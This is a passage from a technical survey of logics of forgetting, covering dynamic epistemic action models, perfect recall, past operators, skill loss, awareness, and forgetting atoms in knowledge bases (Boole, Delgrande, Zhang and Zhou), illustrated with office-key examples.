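An agent can forget whether someone else knows p, and an action model can represent particular cases of this. Suppose p means that the large key fits, and p is common knowledge between Anne and Bill, so the initial model needs only one world. The action model has three events, called skip, doubt and flip. Only flip changes a fact, by reversing the truth value of p. Anne cannot tell skip from doubt, and Bill cannot tell doubt from flip.

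| New world | p | Anne considers possible | Bill considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| (u, skip), actual | true | (u, skip), (u, doubt) | (u, skip) |
| (u, doubt) | true | (u, skip), (u, doubt) | (u, doubt), (u, flip) |
| (u, flip) | false | (u, flip) | (u, doubt), (u, flip) |

Anne still knows p, but she no longer knows whether Bill does, because he knows it at (u, skip) and not at (u, doubt).

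We lack a general rule for choosing such an action model. To make "Bill knows p" false, we had to add a world where p is false and decide what Anne knows there. In the table she knows ¬p there, so at the actual world she is still sure that Bill knows that she knows whether the key fits. We could instead make her ignorant of p in the added world by adding another event that she confuses with flip, but then she would lose that certainty too. The statement "Bill knows p" doesn't determine which loss is smaller.

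Simply taking away more information does not solve the problem. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues define a state of mutual factual ignorance, in which nobody knows any facts and this is common knowledge. Anne is then certain that Bill doesn't know p, so she has not forgotten *whether* he knows it. Their logic can express that some loss of information leaves her in doubt about this, but it does not single out one loss as the result of forgetting a given statement. They give complete axioms for the logic on models with arbitrary accessibility relations and leave the case of S5 knowledge to future research.

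Belardinelli and Zhang come closer with an operation that contracts by a particular statement, which may itself be about beliefs. Any agent who believes the statement starts to consider possible every world in the model where it is false. They give complete reduction axioms for the operation. They also prove that it removes the belief if the model contains a world where the statement is false and the statement is built only from atoms, negated atoms, "and", "or" and B. "Bill believes p" has this form, but the operation cannot add a world where he doesn't believe p if the model lacks one. In its basic, public form, the operation also affects Bill's beliefs about himself, not just Anne's beliefs about him. A more general version allows private changes.

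The operation fails for some other statements about belief. Suppose Alice believes that her office door is closed, and Bob suggests that she might be wrong. She should then give up the belief "it is not the case that the door is open while I believe it is closed". This statement is false only at the world where the door is open, so the operation makes her consider that world possible. But then she no longer believes at either world that the door is closed. This makes the statement true at both worlds, so she still believes it.

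## Does the agent forget, or only suspect that the world has changed?

All the action models for forgetting so far make the agent doubt which key fits her office door by making her suspect that someone has changed the lock, but most people who forget which key fits do not suspect this. The suspicion is hard to avoid in action models because product updates preserve perfect recall, a property that seems to rule out forgetting altogether.

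### Perfect recall

*Merging Frameworks for Interaction* (van Benthem, Gerbrandy and colleagues, 2008) defines perfect recall in terms of histories, each made up of a starting world and the events that have happened since. If history h followed by event e looks the same to the agent as history h′ followed by event e′, then h and h′ must already have looked the same to her. So once she can tell two histories apart, no later event makes her confuse them.

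The rule for arrows in product update guarantees this, since an arrow leads from (w, e) to (v, f) only if one already led from w to v. Van Benthem and colleagues also prove a converse. If the permitted events may differ from one starting world to another, product updates generate exactly those systems of histories that have four properties:

- **Perfect recall**, as just defined.
- **Synchronicity:** the agent always knows how many events have happened.
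- **No miracles:** if she could not tell two events apart on one occasion, they cannot help her to tell two histories apart on another. (The exact version compares only histories connected by the agents' arrows.)
- **Stability:** events do not change facts.

They note that one can drop stability if updates may change facts, as the updates for forgetting do. In their view, the theorem describes the kind of agent that dynamic epistemic logic assumes.

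Applying the three-copy update to the first drawing of the office key shows what perfect recall means for forgetting:

```
Before     u: p ⟲              v: ¬p ⟲

After      (u, skip): p        (v, skip): ¬p
           (u, t):    p        (v, t):    p
           (u, f):    ¬p       (v, f):    ¬p
```

After the update, arrows join all the worlds within each column, but none cross between columns. At the actual world, (u, skip), the agent considers (u, f) possible, where the large key used to fit and no longer does. She still rules out (v, skip), where it never fitted. Someone who had forgotten would consider (v, skip) possible and would have no special reason to consider (u, f).

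### How an agent with perfect recall can lose knowledge

In *Logics of Temporal-Epistemic Actions*, Renne, Sack and Yap (2014) explain that agents with perfect recall do not forget what they knew. It may therefore seem puzzling that an update with perfect recall can represent forgetting.

But perfect recall protects distinctions between histories, and an agent can keep all of these while losing track of the present. When Bill might have flipped the coin unseen, Anne stopped knowing that it showed heads, although her memory was perfect. The solution that van Ditmarsch and colleagues give in *Introspective Forgetting* relies on the same effect, since the agent cannot see which of the three events has taken place. They call this a simulation of forgetting. (The word has its everyday sense here and does not refer to the simulations between models described earlier.)

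### She still knows which key used to fit

We can tell Anne's doubt from real forgetting by asking about the past. The formula Yφ means "φ was true before the last event", and it is true at (w, e) if φ was true at w in the old model. To evaluate it, Yap's *Product Update and Looking Backward* (2006) keeps the old worlds in the model after an update and adds an arrow from each new world back to the world it came from. Sack's *Temporal languages for epistemic programs* (2009) adds a similar "yesterday" operator to dynamic epistemic logic.

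These operators had other uses before anyone applied them to forgetting. For example, they can express what an agent learns from a Moore sentence, such as the caretaker's "the large key fits and you don't know it". Yap observes that an agent who hears such a sentence learns that it was true just before the speaker said it.

Suppose the agent knows p and then forgets it through the three-copy update. Every world she considers possible afterwards is a copy of one she considered possible before, and p was true at all of those. So Yp is true at every world she now considers possible, which means she knows Yp. She knows that the large key used to fit, but not whether it fits now.

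The reduction axioms give an exact result. Because the three events have no real preconditions, [‡p]Yφ, [t]Yφ and [f]Yφ are each equivalent to φ. Therefore:

[‡p]KYφ ↔ K([‡p]Yφ ∧ [t]Yφ ∧ [f]Yφ) ↔ K(φ ∧ φ ∧ φ) ↔ Kφ

After forgetting p, the agent knows that φ was true before if and only if she knew φ at the time. She therefore remembers everything she knew about the earlier situation, including what she knew about p.

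No choice of events would avoid this. Aucher and Herzig (2011), in *Exploring the power of converse events*, present a logic with an operator for what held before an event and a "no-forgetting" axiom, which generalises perfect recall. The axiom states that if an agent knows φ will be true whichever event happens, then she knows φ after any event. For any two events e and g, we can then reason as follows:

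1. p → [e]Yp, because if p is true now, it will have been true before e.
2. Kp → K[e]Yp, because the agent knows the first line and can apply it to what she knows.
3. Kp → [g]KYp, by the no-forgetting axiom, because the second line holds for every e.

Their general axioms let atoms change truth value, so the argument also covers events that change facts. No published work appears to draw this conclusion about forgetting, though it follows directly from principles stated by Yap and by Aucher and Herzig. It also applies to forgetting compound statements and to the variants that Fernández-Duque and colleagues define, since all of them build the new model from copies of the old worlds and add no arrows between copies of worlds that the agent could tell apart.

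Repeating the action does not remove the memory. If she forgets p twice, she no longer knows Yp, because she was already unsure of p before the second event. But she knows YYp, that p was true two events ago. Forgetting p twice had the same effect as forgetting it once only because the language could not mention the past.

Her knowledge of the past can also restore her knowledge of the present. Suppose the caretaker tells her that nobody has changed the lock, which we can write as p ↔ Yp. His announcement deletes (u, f), where p was true and has become false. Only (u, skip) and (u, t) remain among the worlds she considers possible, so she knows p again. The caretaker has not told her which key fits, so someone who had forgotten would probably have to go on trying keys.

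### Does the missing past matter?

A defender of the three-copy model can reply that the language of *Introspective Forgetting* has no operator for the past, so the model gives the right answer to every question we can express in that language. In the drawing, (u, f) and (v, skip) agree on p, and from each the agent considers both p-worlds and ¬p-worlds possible. They are bisimilar, so no formula about present facts and knowledge distinguishes a lock that someone has changed from one that always took the other key. Likewise, (u, skip) is bisimilar to the actual world in the original drawing of the agent who has forgotten. Her reason for doubting p therefore makes no difference to what she can now infer about the keys.

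Leaving out the past also keeps the logic simple. Yap shows that reduction axioms cannot eliminate a past operator. For example, one agent may know p before it is publicly announced while another does not. After the announcement, the same formulas about present facts and knowledge may be true in both agents' situations, so those formulas cannot express the difference in what the agents knew before. Yap left the completeness of her system open. Aucher and Herzig's logic is complete, but it represents events as arrows between worlds instead of computing a new model for each update.

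The reply is weaker if the model is meant to explain the office-key story, in which the agent once knew which key fits. When we add a way to express this past knowledge, the model attributes too much knowledge to her.

We could instead record the past in an atom. Let r mean "the large key fitted yesterday", and suppose the agent knows both p and r. In the action model, she cannot tell skip from an event that reverses both p and r. After the update, she considers two worlds possible, one where both atoms are true and one where both are false. She no longer knows p or r, but she still knows p ↔ r, that the lock has not changed. This describes forgetting better, since hearing that nobody has changed the lock would no longer help her. But no real event changes which key fitted yesterday, so we can no longer read the postconditions as changes to the world. Each past moment also needs its own atoms,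 and if we added a real past operator to the language, it would still be true that she knows what held before the update.

### Remembering that one knew

Some memory of the past is part of the story. A person who has forgotten which key fits often remembers that she once knew. The discussion in *Introspective Forgetting* proposes an operator for converse events, which look back to the situation before an event, to express this. In the present notation, she remembers having known whether p if the following formula is true:

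KY(Kp ∨ K¬p)

The three-copy model makes the formula true for any introspective agent who knew p. She knew that she knew p, so by the result above she still knows that she knew it. If each event has the precondition Kp ∨ K¬p, the formula is true even without introspection, because the update copies only worlds where she knew whether p.

This agent remembers more than that she once knew, however, because she also remembers what she knew. The usual experience is to remember having known the answer without remembering the answer itself:

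KY(Kp ∨ K¬p) ∧ ¬KYp ∧ ¬KY¬p

No product update can produce this state from one in which she knows whether p. If she knew p before the update, she knows Yp after it, and if she knew ¬p, she knows Y¬p, so one of the last two parts must be false.

The three-copy model does fit an agent who returns after a year's absence. She remembers that the large key opened the office when she left, and she remembers knowing it, but she can't be sure it still does. Her information is out of date, but she has not forgotten any of it.

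### Forgetting an event

People also forget what happened. For example, someone who locked her office may later wonder whether she did. With converse events, ⟨lock⁻⟩⊤ means that the event "lock" has just taken place. Aucher and Herzig use such formulas to describe how an agent perceives events. If she locks the door without paying attention, her uncertainty satisfies:

[lock]K(⟨lock⁻⟩⊤ ∨ ⟨skip⁻⟩⊤)

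She knows that she either locked the door or did nothing, but not which. She is uncertain about the past, but she has been from the start. If she noticed herself locking the door, she knew ⟨lock⁻⟩⊤ immediately afterwards, and the argument about past facts applies here too. After any further event, she still knows that she locked the door just before that event. An event with a postcondition could make her suspect that someone has since unlocked it, but postconditions set only the present values of atoms and do not change what she did.

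Agents can also lose count of events. In an approach by Dégremont, Löwe and Witzel, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal aspects of Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, an agent notices an event only if it changes what she knows about matters other than time. If the caretaker announces twice that the large key fits, she learns nothing new from the second announcement, so she doesn't know whether one event has happened or two. This violates synchronicity. Here too, the agent fails to notice an event rather than forgetting it.

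The action models of Renne and colleagues are more flexible because they can contain several successive moments. Besides arrows for what the agent considers possible, they have arrows for the order of events. Such a model may have or lack perfect recall, and one that lacks it can represent an agent who forgets what the caretaker told her.

Suppose she starts out not knowing which key fits, so arrows join u and v. There are two sequences of events, and both begin with an event that copies the original model. In the first, the caretaker then tells her that the large key fits ("told large") and time passes ("later large"). In the second, he tells her that it does not ("told small") and time passes ("later small"). "Told large" and "later large" have precondition p, while "told small" and "later small" have precondition ¬p. She can tell the two announcements apart when she hears them, but she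 cannot tell "later large" from "later small".

| World | p | She considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| (u, told large) | true | (u, told large) |
| (v, told small) | false | (v, told small) |
| (u, later large), actual | true | (u, later large), (v, later small) |
| (v, later small) | false | (u, later large), (v, later small) |

At the actual world, she doesn't know whether p is true now or whether it was true at the previous moment. She does know that she knew the answer then, because she knew it in both histories she considers possible. Ordinary product updates could not produce this combination. She has forgotten which announcement the caretaker made, and with it which key fits. If he now tells her that nobody has changed the lock, she learns nothing.

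The construction works only because she learned and forgot the fact in the same action. Renne and colleagues keep the usual rule that an arrow between new worlds requires an arrow between the old worlds they came from. If she already knew p when the action began, there was no arrow from u to v, so she could not come to confuse (u, later large) with (v, later small). To forget something she knew from the start, she would need a new arrow between worlds she could previously tell apart.

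## Can an agent forget by losing distinctions between worlds?

Several logics of knowledge allow such arrows. They leave the facts alone, so they cannot supply a ¬p-world by changing p in a copy. The world has to be in the model already, cut off from the actual one. Four worlds are enough to compare these logics:

```
w1: p, q ⟲        w2: ¬p, q ⟲
w3: p, ¬q ⟲       w4: ¬p, ¬q ⟲
```

As before, p means that the large key fits the office door and q that the small key fits the cabinet. The actual world is w1. Each world has an arrow only to itself, so the agent knows both p and q. She also knows r, that her office is on the second floor, which is true at all four worlds. To forget p, she needs an arrow from w1 to w2 or w4. If she gains only the arrow to w2, she still knows q, and if she gains only the arrow to w4, she still knows p ↔ q.

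### Agents who remember only the latest event

In product update, each new arrow depends on an old arrow between worlds and an arrow between events. Van Benthem and Liu (2004), in *Diversity of Logical Agents in Games*, treat the old arrow as the agent's memory and the arrow between events as her observation of what is happening now. They define a "forgetful updater" by dropping the memory:

An arrow leads from (w, e) to (v, f) if and only if one leads from e to f.

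Suppose nothing happens, so that the action model contains only the event skip. All four worlds remain, and arrows now lead from each of them to all the others. The agent has forgotten p, but also q and p ↔ q. She still knows r, though only because no world in the model makes it false. If ∀φ means that φ is true at every world of the model, the reduction axiom for knowledge becomes:

[U,e]Kφ ↔ (pre(e) → the conjunction of ∀[U,f]φ for all events f accessible from e)

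This axiom has ∀ where the usual one has K, so what the agent knew before the event no longer matters. To lose only p, she would have to observe q again while forgetting p. If the action model has two events she can tell apart, one with precondition q and one with precondition ¬q, the only new arrow from w1 leads to w2.

Forgetful updating, unlike ordinary product update, can produce a state in which the agent remembers having known the answer but not what it was. After skip, she considers (w2, skip) possible, where the large key never fitted, so she doesn't know Yp. But at each of the four old worlds she knew whether p was true, so she still knows that she once knew the answer.

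If the caretaker tells her that nobody has changed the lock, she learns nothing, as we would expect of someone who has forgotten.

The drawback is that the same update can now give different results in bisimilar models. If we remove w2, w3 and w4 before the update, no formula about facts and knowledge changes its truth value at w1, but the agent then forgets nothing when skip is executed. The axiom needs ∀ because what she forgets depends on worlds she had already excluded.

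For the same reason, a forgetful updater never forgets an ordinary public announcement, because the announcement deletes the worlds she would need to become uncertain again. Van Benthem and Liu at first identified forgetful updaters with memory-free agents, who cannot distinguish two histories if their last events look the same. Josh Snyder pointed out a case where the two kinds of agent differ. A forgetful updater learns p from one event and still knows it after the next, because the second update eliminates the only ¬p-world. A memory-free agent would no longer know p, because she confuses the actual history with an earlier one that ended in the same event.

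Liu's *Diversity of Agents* (2006) avoids the problem by keeping every world. An announcement only cuts the arrows between worlds where the announced statement is true and worlds where it is false, and a memory-free agent keeps only the latest cut. Suppose the caretaker tells her p and then q. The second announcement separates w1 and w2 from w3 and w4 but restores the arrow from w1 to w2, so hearing about the cabinet makes her forget which key fits the office.

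Liu also describes agents who remember the latest event and the k events before it. With k = 1, the agent knows both facts after the second announcement. If the caretaker then announces r, which has nothing to do with the keys, the agent forgets p but remembers q. This models limited memory, but it doesn't explain why someone forgets one fact and remembers an older one. Limited memory can still be enough for some purposes. Van Benthem and Liu mention Tit-for-Tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that copies the opponent's last move. It won against much more sophisticated rivals, although a player who remembers only the last move cannot know the score.

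### Losing a skill

In *Epistemic Skills*, Liang and Wáng (2024) base an agent's knowledge on the skills she uses to tell worlds apart. A label on each pair of worlds lists the skills that do *not* separate them. World v is accessible from w if and only if all the agent's skills are on the label for w and v, so she can distinguish the two worlds if she has even one skill that is not on it. Downskilling removes some of her skills and changes nothing else in the model.

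Suppose the agent tells which key fits the office by its colour and which fits the cabinet by its shape. The label for each world paired with itself lists both skills. The labels for w1 and the other worlds are:

| Pair | Atoms on which the worlds differ | Skills that do not separate them |
|---|---|---|
| w1 and w2 | p | shape |
| w1 and w3 | q | colour |
| w1 and w4 | p and q | none |

While she has both skills, only w1 is accessible from w1. If she can no longer recognise colours, her remaining skill is on the label for w1 and w2, so w2 also becomes accessible from w1. She forgets p and p ↔ q but still knows q and r. The three-copy action model has the same effect on her knowledge of these facts.

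Different labels would change what she forgets. If she had recognised both keys by colour, she would have lost q as well. If colour alone separated w1 from w4, and shape separated w1 from w2 and w3, she would have lost q but kept p ↔ q. The labels therefore determine what she loses, as a plausibility ordering does in contraction. They seem better suited to forgetting, because they record how she knows something rather than what she would find likely if it were false. But they do not follow from what she knows, so someone still has to supply them.

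Regaining the lost skill restores all her knowledge, since downskilling changed only her set of skills. But downskilling can break introspection, because the labels must be symmetric but need not make accessibility transitive. An agent may start with S5 knowledge, lose a skill, and then be unable to tell w from v or v from x while still telling w from x. She then knows things without knowing that she knows them. The action models for forgetting never have this effect.

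With several agents, downskilling is public because each agent has the same skills at every world. In the two-world model, Anne knows which key fits and Bill does not. If Anne loses the skill that separates the worlds, she too has arrows between them. Bill is ignorant at both worlds, so Anne still knows that he is ignorant. She also knew this after the flipping update, but not after the three-copy update.

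Liang and Wáng call a fact forgettable if the agent could cease to know it by losing some set of skills. Their language has a quantifier for this, along with operators for losing particular skills and for several kinds of group knowledge. They study how hard it is to check whether a formula is true at a given world of a finite model:

- Without quantifiers over skills, the time needed grows only polynomially with the size of the model and the formula. To evaluate a downskilling, an algorithm edits one agent's skill set and continues with the rest of the formula.
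- With quantifiers, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The proof encodes a game in which two players take turns moving along unused edges of a graph until one of them is stuck. Each edge becomes a skill.

Testing whether a formula is true in at least one model is PSPACE-complete for the logics without common knowledge, updates or quantifiers, and EXPTIME-complete if we add common knowledge. For the full language, Liang and Wáng leave open the complexity of this test and the problem of finding a complete proof system.

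### Cancelling an observation

An agent could also forget by losing the result of a particular observation. Rajaratnam, Levesque and colleagues (2014), in *Forgetting in Action*, develop this idea in the situation calculus, a first-order logic of action in which a situation consists of a starting state and the actions performed since. Their model keeps two relations between situations. One records every situation that was possible at the start and has developed through the same actions. The other, which defines knowledge, leaves out pairs that an observation has separated:

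- After an observation a, the agent no longer confuses situations that differ on what a reveals.
- After the action forget(a), that separation no longer counts. She confuses the two situations again unless another observation also separates them.

The agent therefore forgets the result of an observation rather than a statement. Suppose she at first considers all four worlds possible. She tries the large key in the office door and learns p, then tries the small key in the cabinet and learns q. If she forgets the result of the first trial, w2 becomes possible again, but the second trial still excludes w3 and w4. She loses her knowledge of p and of p ↔ q but still knows q.

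Now suppose she learned p from the office door and p ↔ q from a note saying that the locks take different keys, and then inferred q. If she forgets the result at the office door, w4 becomes possible instead, and she loses q. Abe and Bob differed in the same way when they revised identical beliefs held for different reasons. A history of observations represents this difference, which a belief set could not, and determines what the agent keeps without any ranking.

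Cancelling an observation can also remove less knowledge than forgetting an atom does. Rajaratnam and colleagues describe a robot that knows a door's code is either C1 or C2, downloads the code, opens the door and then forgets the download. Afterwards, it still knows that exactly one of the two codes is right. If we treat "the code is C1" as an atom and apply the three-copy update, the robot loses this knowledge too, because making the atom true or false in a copy doesn't change whether C2 is the code.

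The robot remembers that it downloaded a code because the situation still contains that action. Rajaratnam and colleagues compare this to the psychological distinction between semantic memory, for facts, and episodic memory, for events. Their agents lose only semantic memory, so they can remember having known something without remembering what it was.

However, these agents cannot forget everything. If p was true in every situation that was possible at the start, the forget action has no ¬p-situation to bring back. Later actions can also make a fact impossible to forget. A robot that has walked through a door cannot forget that the door was open, because there is no possible situation in which it walked through a closed door.

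Rajaratnam and colleagues compare their forgetting with AGM contraction. They define contraction by a forgettable φ as cancelling the observation that revealed whether φ was true, and state that the result satisfies versions of the six basic postulates. Closure, success, inclusion and extensionality carry over almost unchanged, but the other two differ:

- **Vacuity** applies only if the agent knows neither φ nor ¬φ. If she knows ¬φ, cancelling the observation removes that knowledge, whereas AGM contraction by φ would change nothing.
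- **Recovery** says that if she knew φ, she regains all her old knowledge by adding either φ or ¬φ to what is left. Adding a statement here is a logical operation, because she may be unable to repeat the observation. A robot that checked the bedroom light and then went to the kitchen can't look again from there.

Cancelling one observation makes an agent forget a fact only if her other observations do not imply it, a condition that the definition of "forgettable" omits. Suppose the agent has observed p, q and p ↔ q separately. None of these observations affects the keys, and after the first, neither of the others changes whether she knows p, so p counts as forgettable. Yet if she cancels the observation of p, the other two still exclude every world where p is false, so she continues to know p. This is the right result for a perfect reasoner, who can work p out again.

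When an agent loses a skill or cancels an observation, she keeps all her old arrows and may gain new ones. The new model is therefore a simulation of the old one, in the sense van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues used in their 2025 work on mutual ignorance. Simulations can also add worlds that the old model lacked, but skills and observations have the advantage of picking out one simulation.

### Putting a fact out of mind

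People also say that they have forgotten something when it has merely slipped their mind. Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada, in *Inference, Promotion, and the Dynamics of Awareness*, represent this without changing the arrows. They give each world a set of statements that the agent has in mind there, and Eφ means that she has φ in mind. Kφ now expresses implicit knowledge, and she knows φ explicitly if K(φ ∧ Eφ) is true. Neglecting a statement removes it from the set at every world.

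Suppose the agent has p, q and p ∧ q in mind at all four worlds, and then neglects p. She no longer knows p explicitly, but Kp is still true. She still knows q explicitly, and also p ∧ q, because the set of formulas she has in mind need not contain the consequences of its members. To regain explicit knowledge of p, she only has to consider it again, without asking the caretaker or trying the lock. The agent in the original story could not regain her knowledge this way, since she might think about the office key all day without remembering which one it is.

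Van Benthem and Velázquez-Quesada also allow her to neglect p without noticing. In their action model, she drops p in the actual event, but her only arrow from it leads to an event where she doesn't. Afterwards she does not have p in mind but believes that she does. Their definition of explicit knowledge, K(p ∧ Ep), remains true, so she oddly counts as explicitly knowing a fact she no longer has in mind. An older definition by Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, Kp ∧ Ep, avoids this.

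An agent loses more if her awareness concerns atoms. *Awareness and Forgetting of Facts and Agents* (van Ditmarsch and French, 2009) proposes logics for agents who become aware of facts or other agents and forget about them. *Action models for knowledge and awareness* (van Ditmarsch, French and Velázquez-Quesada, 2012) gives each event a set of atoms that it adds to an agent's awareness and a set that it removes. An agent is aware of a statement only if she is aware of every atom in it. If she becomes unaware of p at w1, she loses explicit knowledge of p, p ∧ q, p ∨ q and even p ∨ ¬p, but keeps q. She also cannot know explicitly that she doesn't know p, whereas the agents in *Introspective Forgetting* always know that they don't know p.

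The 2012 paper also defines speculative knowledge. An agent speculatively knows whatever is true at every accessible world however we reinterpret the atoms she is unaware of. If p is the only such atom, she speculatively knows a factual statement φ if and only if K(φ(⊤) ∧ φ(⊥)) is true. This is the same test as for what she knows after the three-copy update. For example, she speculatively knows p ∨ q because she knows q.

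But the arrows still exclude every ¬p-world, so if she simply becomes aware of p again, she immediately knows it. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues meet the same problem with Alfred, a football fan who reads that there was also a rugby match. If the action only adds the match to his awareness, he immediately knows who won, because the result is the same at all the worlds he considers possible. They therefore use an action with postconditions that make the result vary between worlds. We could remind the agent of the office key without giving her the answer by using an event that she cannot tell from one that reverses p. But this is the two-copy action model, so she would again know which key used to fit.

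## How do knowledge-representation methods forget an atom?

When an agent becomes unaware of p, the atom disappears from everything she explicitly knows. In knowledge representation, forgetting p is a similar operation on a knowledge base Γ, which encodes information as logical sentences so that programs can reason with it. The operation removes all information about p and keeps all other information. *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting* (Delgrande, 2017) lists several uses, such as removing irrelevant atoms, which may speed up queries, hiding private information, and reusing part of a knowledge base elsewhere.

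George Boole described the basic operation in 1854. Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter made it well known in knowledge representation with *Forget It!* (1994). They were interested in programs that act, which should be able to drop information about earlier actions and states while keeping information about the present and the possible future.

### Three definitions for factual statements

Suppose Γ contains finitely many factual sentences and φ is their conjunction. As before, φ(⊤) and φ(⊥) are the results of replacing p by a true and by a false statement. We can define the result of forgetting p in three ways:

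- **By substitution.** This is Boole's definition. The result is φ(⊤) ∨ φ(⊥).
- **By consequences.** The result is the strongest statement without p that follows from φ.
- **By worlds.** The result is true at every world that differs at most on p from some world where φ is true.

Here are the calculations for p ∧ q and p ↔ q, where p again means that the large key fits the office door and q that the small key fits the cabinet:

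| | p ∧ q | p ↔ q |
|---|---|---|
| φ(⊤) | q | q |
| φ(⊥) | ⊥ | ¬q |
| φ(⊤) ∨ φ(⊥) | q | q ∨ ¬q |
| Worlds before | (p, q) | (p, q), (¬p, ¬q) |
| Worlds after | (p, q), (¬p, q) | all four |

Forgetting p from p ∧ q leaves q. Forgetting it from p ↔ q leaves nothing, since q ∨ ¬q is a logical truth.

The three definitions always agree. The statement φ(⊤) ∨ φ(⊥) is true at a world if and only if at least one truth value of p would make φ true there, which is the condition in the third definition. It also follows from φ, because at each world φ has the same truth value as φ(⊤) or φ(⊥). Any statement ψ without p that follows from φ is true at all the φ-worlds. Changing p cannot make ψ false, so ψ is also true at the added worlds and therefore follows from φ(⊤) ∨ φ(⊥). This makes φ(⊤) ∨ φ(⊥) the strongest consequence of φ without p.

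Forgetting an atom preserves information that depends on it only as an intermediate step. For example, forgetting q from p → q and q → r leaves p → r. Delgrande describes a method that starts by writing Γ as a set of clauses, here ¬p ∨ q and ¬q ∨ r. Whenever one clause contains the unwanted atom and another contains its negation, the method joins what is left of the two, which gives ¬p ∨ r. It then deletes every clause that contains the atom or its negation.

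Eiter and Kern-Isberner, in *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective*, describe a knowledge base about meals with three rules: there will be red or white wine, fish calls for white, and beef calls for red. Someone who doesn't care about fish can forget the atom "fish". No clause contains "fish" without a negation, so the fish rule has nothing to join with, and the other two rules stay the same.

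We have to forget p in the whole knowledge base at once, because forgetting it sentence by sentence can lose too much. If Γ contains p and p → q, forgetting p in each sentence separately leaves nothing, but forgetting it in their conjunction leaves q.

A single substitution at most doubles the length of φ, but repeating it for many atoms can make the result exponentially long. *Propositional Independence* (2011) shows that no method can forget atoms in polynomial time in general unless the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes of increasingly hard problems, collapses to its first level. It also introduces a finer operation, literal forgetting, which can remove the information that p is true and keep the information that p is false. To forget the literal p, we add, for each φ-world where p is true, the world that differs from it only in making p false. [†p], forgetting that p, changes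 the worlds an agent considers possible in the same way. Delgrande shows that forgetting the literal ¬p and then the literal p amounts to forgetting the atom, just as [‡p] is equivalent to forgetting that p and then that ¬p.

### Keeping the consequences in a smaller vocabulary

Different logics have acquired different definitions of forgetting, and Delgrande proposes a single one for all of them:

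forget(Γ, p) = the sentences in Cn(Γ) that do not contain p

This is the second definition above, except that it does not assume a single sentence can express the result. It requires only a consequence relation that meets three conditions: premises follow from themselves, consequences of consequences are consequences, and adding premises never removes a conclusion. Delgrande regards Boole's formula as a way of computing this set in propositional logic rather than as the definition of forgetting. The formula does not make sense for some kinds of logic program, for example, because the disjunction of two programs is not a program.

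He proves the main properties of forgetting for every such logic at once:

- Everything in forget(Γ, p) follows from Γ, so forgetting adds no information.
- Equivalent knowledge bases give the same result, however we write them.
- The result contains all its own consequences in the smaller vocabulary.
- Forgetting p and q together, or one after the other in either order, gives the same result.

In first-order logic, one can forget a name as well as a predicate. Suppose Γ states that John and Sue are two different students. Forgetting the name "John" leaves the information that Sue is a student and that there is at least one other student.

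The set forget(Γ, p) always exists, but it may not be equivalent to any finite list of sentences. A single sentence equivalent to it is called a uniform interpolant. Boole's formula always provides one in propositional logic, but one does not always exist in first-order logic. Lin and Reiter's definition of forgetting a predicate compares whole models and can require more than first-order sentences can express, whereas Delgrande's compares only which sentences follow.

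Delgrande's definition can remove items of vocabulary but not arbitrary statements. Suppose Γ implies that John is a student, and we try to forget this by keeping only the consequences of Γ that do not contain the sentence "John is a student". One of these is "Someone is identical to John and is a student", which again implies that John is a student. Delgrande points out that removing the statement properly would require AGM contraction.

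For this reason Delgrande does not count contraction as forgetting. Contraction removes an assertion about the world but not the ability to make it, and it requires a choice about what else to give up. Forgetting shrinks the language, and the logic, Γ and the atom together determine a unique result. He also suggests that accounts that treat forgetting as becoming ignorant describe a form of contraction.

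This is a strange use of the word "forget" for the agent with the office key, because she can still talk about the key when she asks the caretaker which one fits. Delgrande defines a variant that suits her better, which adds back all the consequences of forget(Γ, p) in the original language. She can then say that the large key fits or doesn't, but she has no information about which.

### Why substitution fails for statements about knowledge

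S5 has a relation of logical consequence, so Delgrande's definition applies to knowledge bases that contain K. Boole's formula does not carry over. Zhang and Zhou (2009), in *Knowledge Forgetting*, consider an agent who knows neither p nor ¬p. Substitution in ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p gives:

- with ⊤ for p: ¬K⊤ ∧ ¬K⊥
- with ⊥ for p: ¬K⊥ ∧ ¬K⊤

The agent knows every logical truth, so ¬K⊤ is false. Both lines are therefore contradictions, and so is their disjunction. Forgetting about the office key would turn a consistent description of an agent who is ignorant about the key into a contradiction, when the result should contain no information at all.

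Substitution can also create knowledge. It turns K(p ↔ q) into Kq ∨ K¬q, which means "she knows whether the small key fits the cabinet". But she can know that the two locks take different keys without knowing which key fits which lock.

Both errors occur because replacing p by ⊤ or ⊥ gives it the same truth value at every world, whereas an agent who is ignorant of p considers both p-worlds and ¬p-worlds possible.

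### Bisimilarity except for one atom

Zhang and Zhou instead adapt the third definition, replacing worlds with Kripke models. A model satisfies forget(Γ, p) if and only if it is bisimilar, except for the truth values of p, to some model of Γ.

Changing the truth value of p at worlds in the models of Γ would not be enough to forget p. Suppose Γ states that the agent knows q but doesn't know whether p. Every S5 model of Γ has at least two worlds, one where p is true and one where it is false. Forgetting p should leave only Kq, which is also true in a model with a single world. Changing the truth values of p can't turn two worlds into one, but bisimilar models may have different numbers of worlds. Delgrande uses a similar example to show that ignoring an atom in each model can fail in modal logic.

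Logicians express the same idea with a bisimulation quantifier. The formula ∃pφ is true in a model if φ is true in some model that is bisimilar to it except for p. Forgetting p from φ means finding a formula equivalent to ∃pφ that contains neither p nor the quantifier. According to *Uniform Interpolation in Distributed Knowledge Modal Logics* (Wang and Fang, 2026), Ghilardi and Zawadowski began this line of research in 1995, and Visser did so independently in 1996.

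For a factual φ, Zhang and Zhou prove that forgetting p from Kφ gives K(φ(⊤) ∨ φ(⊥)). Boole's formula works after all if we apply it inside the K. They also give examples that include a disjunction of two statements about knowledge:

| Before | After forgetting p |
|---|---|
| K(p ∧ q) | Kq |
| K(p ∨ q) | nothing |
| Kp ∨ Kq | nothing |

In the last row, the agent knows at least one of the two facts. The known fact might be p, so once we drop the information about p, we cannot conclude anything about q.

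### Four postulates

Zhang and Zhou call a formula irrelevant to p if it is equivalent to one that does not contain p. They then propose four postulates for a knowledge base Γ′ that results from forgetting p:

- **Weakening:** Γ implies Γ′.
- **Positive persistence:** if φ is irrelevant to p and follows from Γ, it follows from Γ′.
- **Negative persistence:** if φ is irrelevant to p and does not follow from Γ, it does not follow from Γ′.
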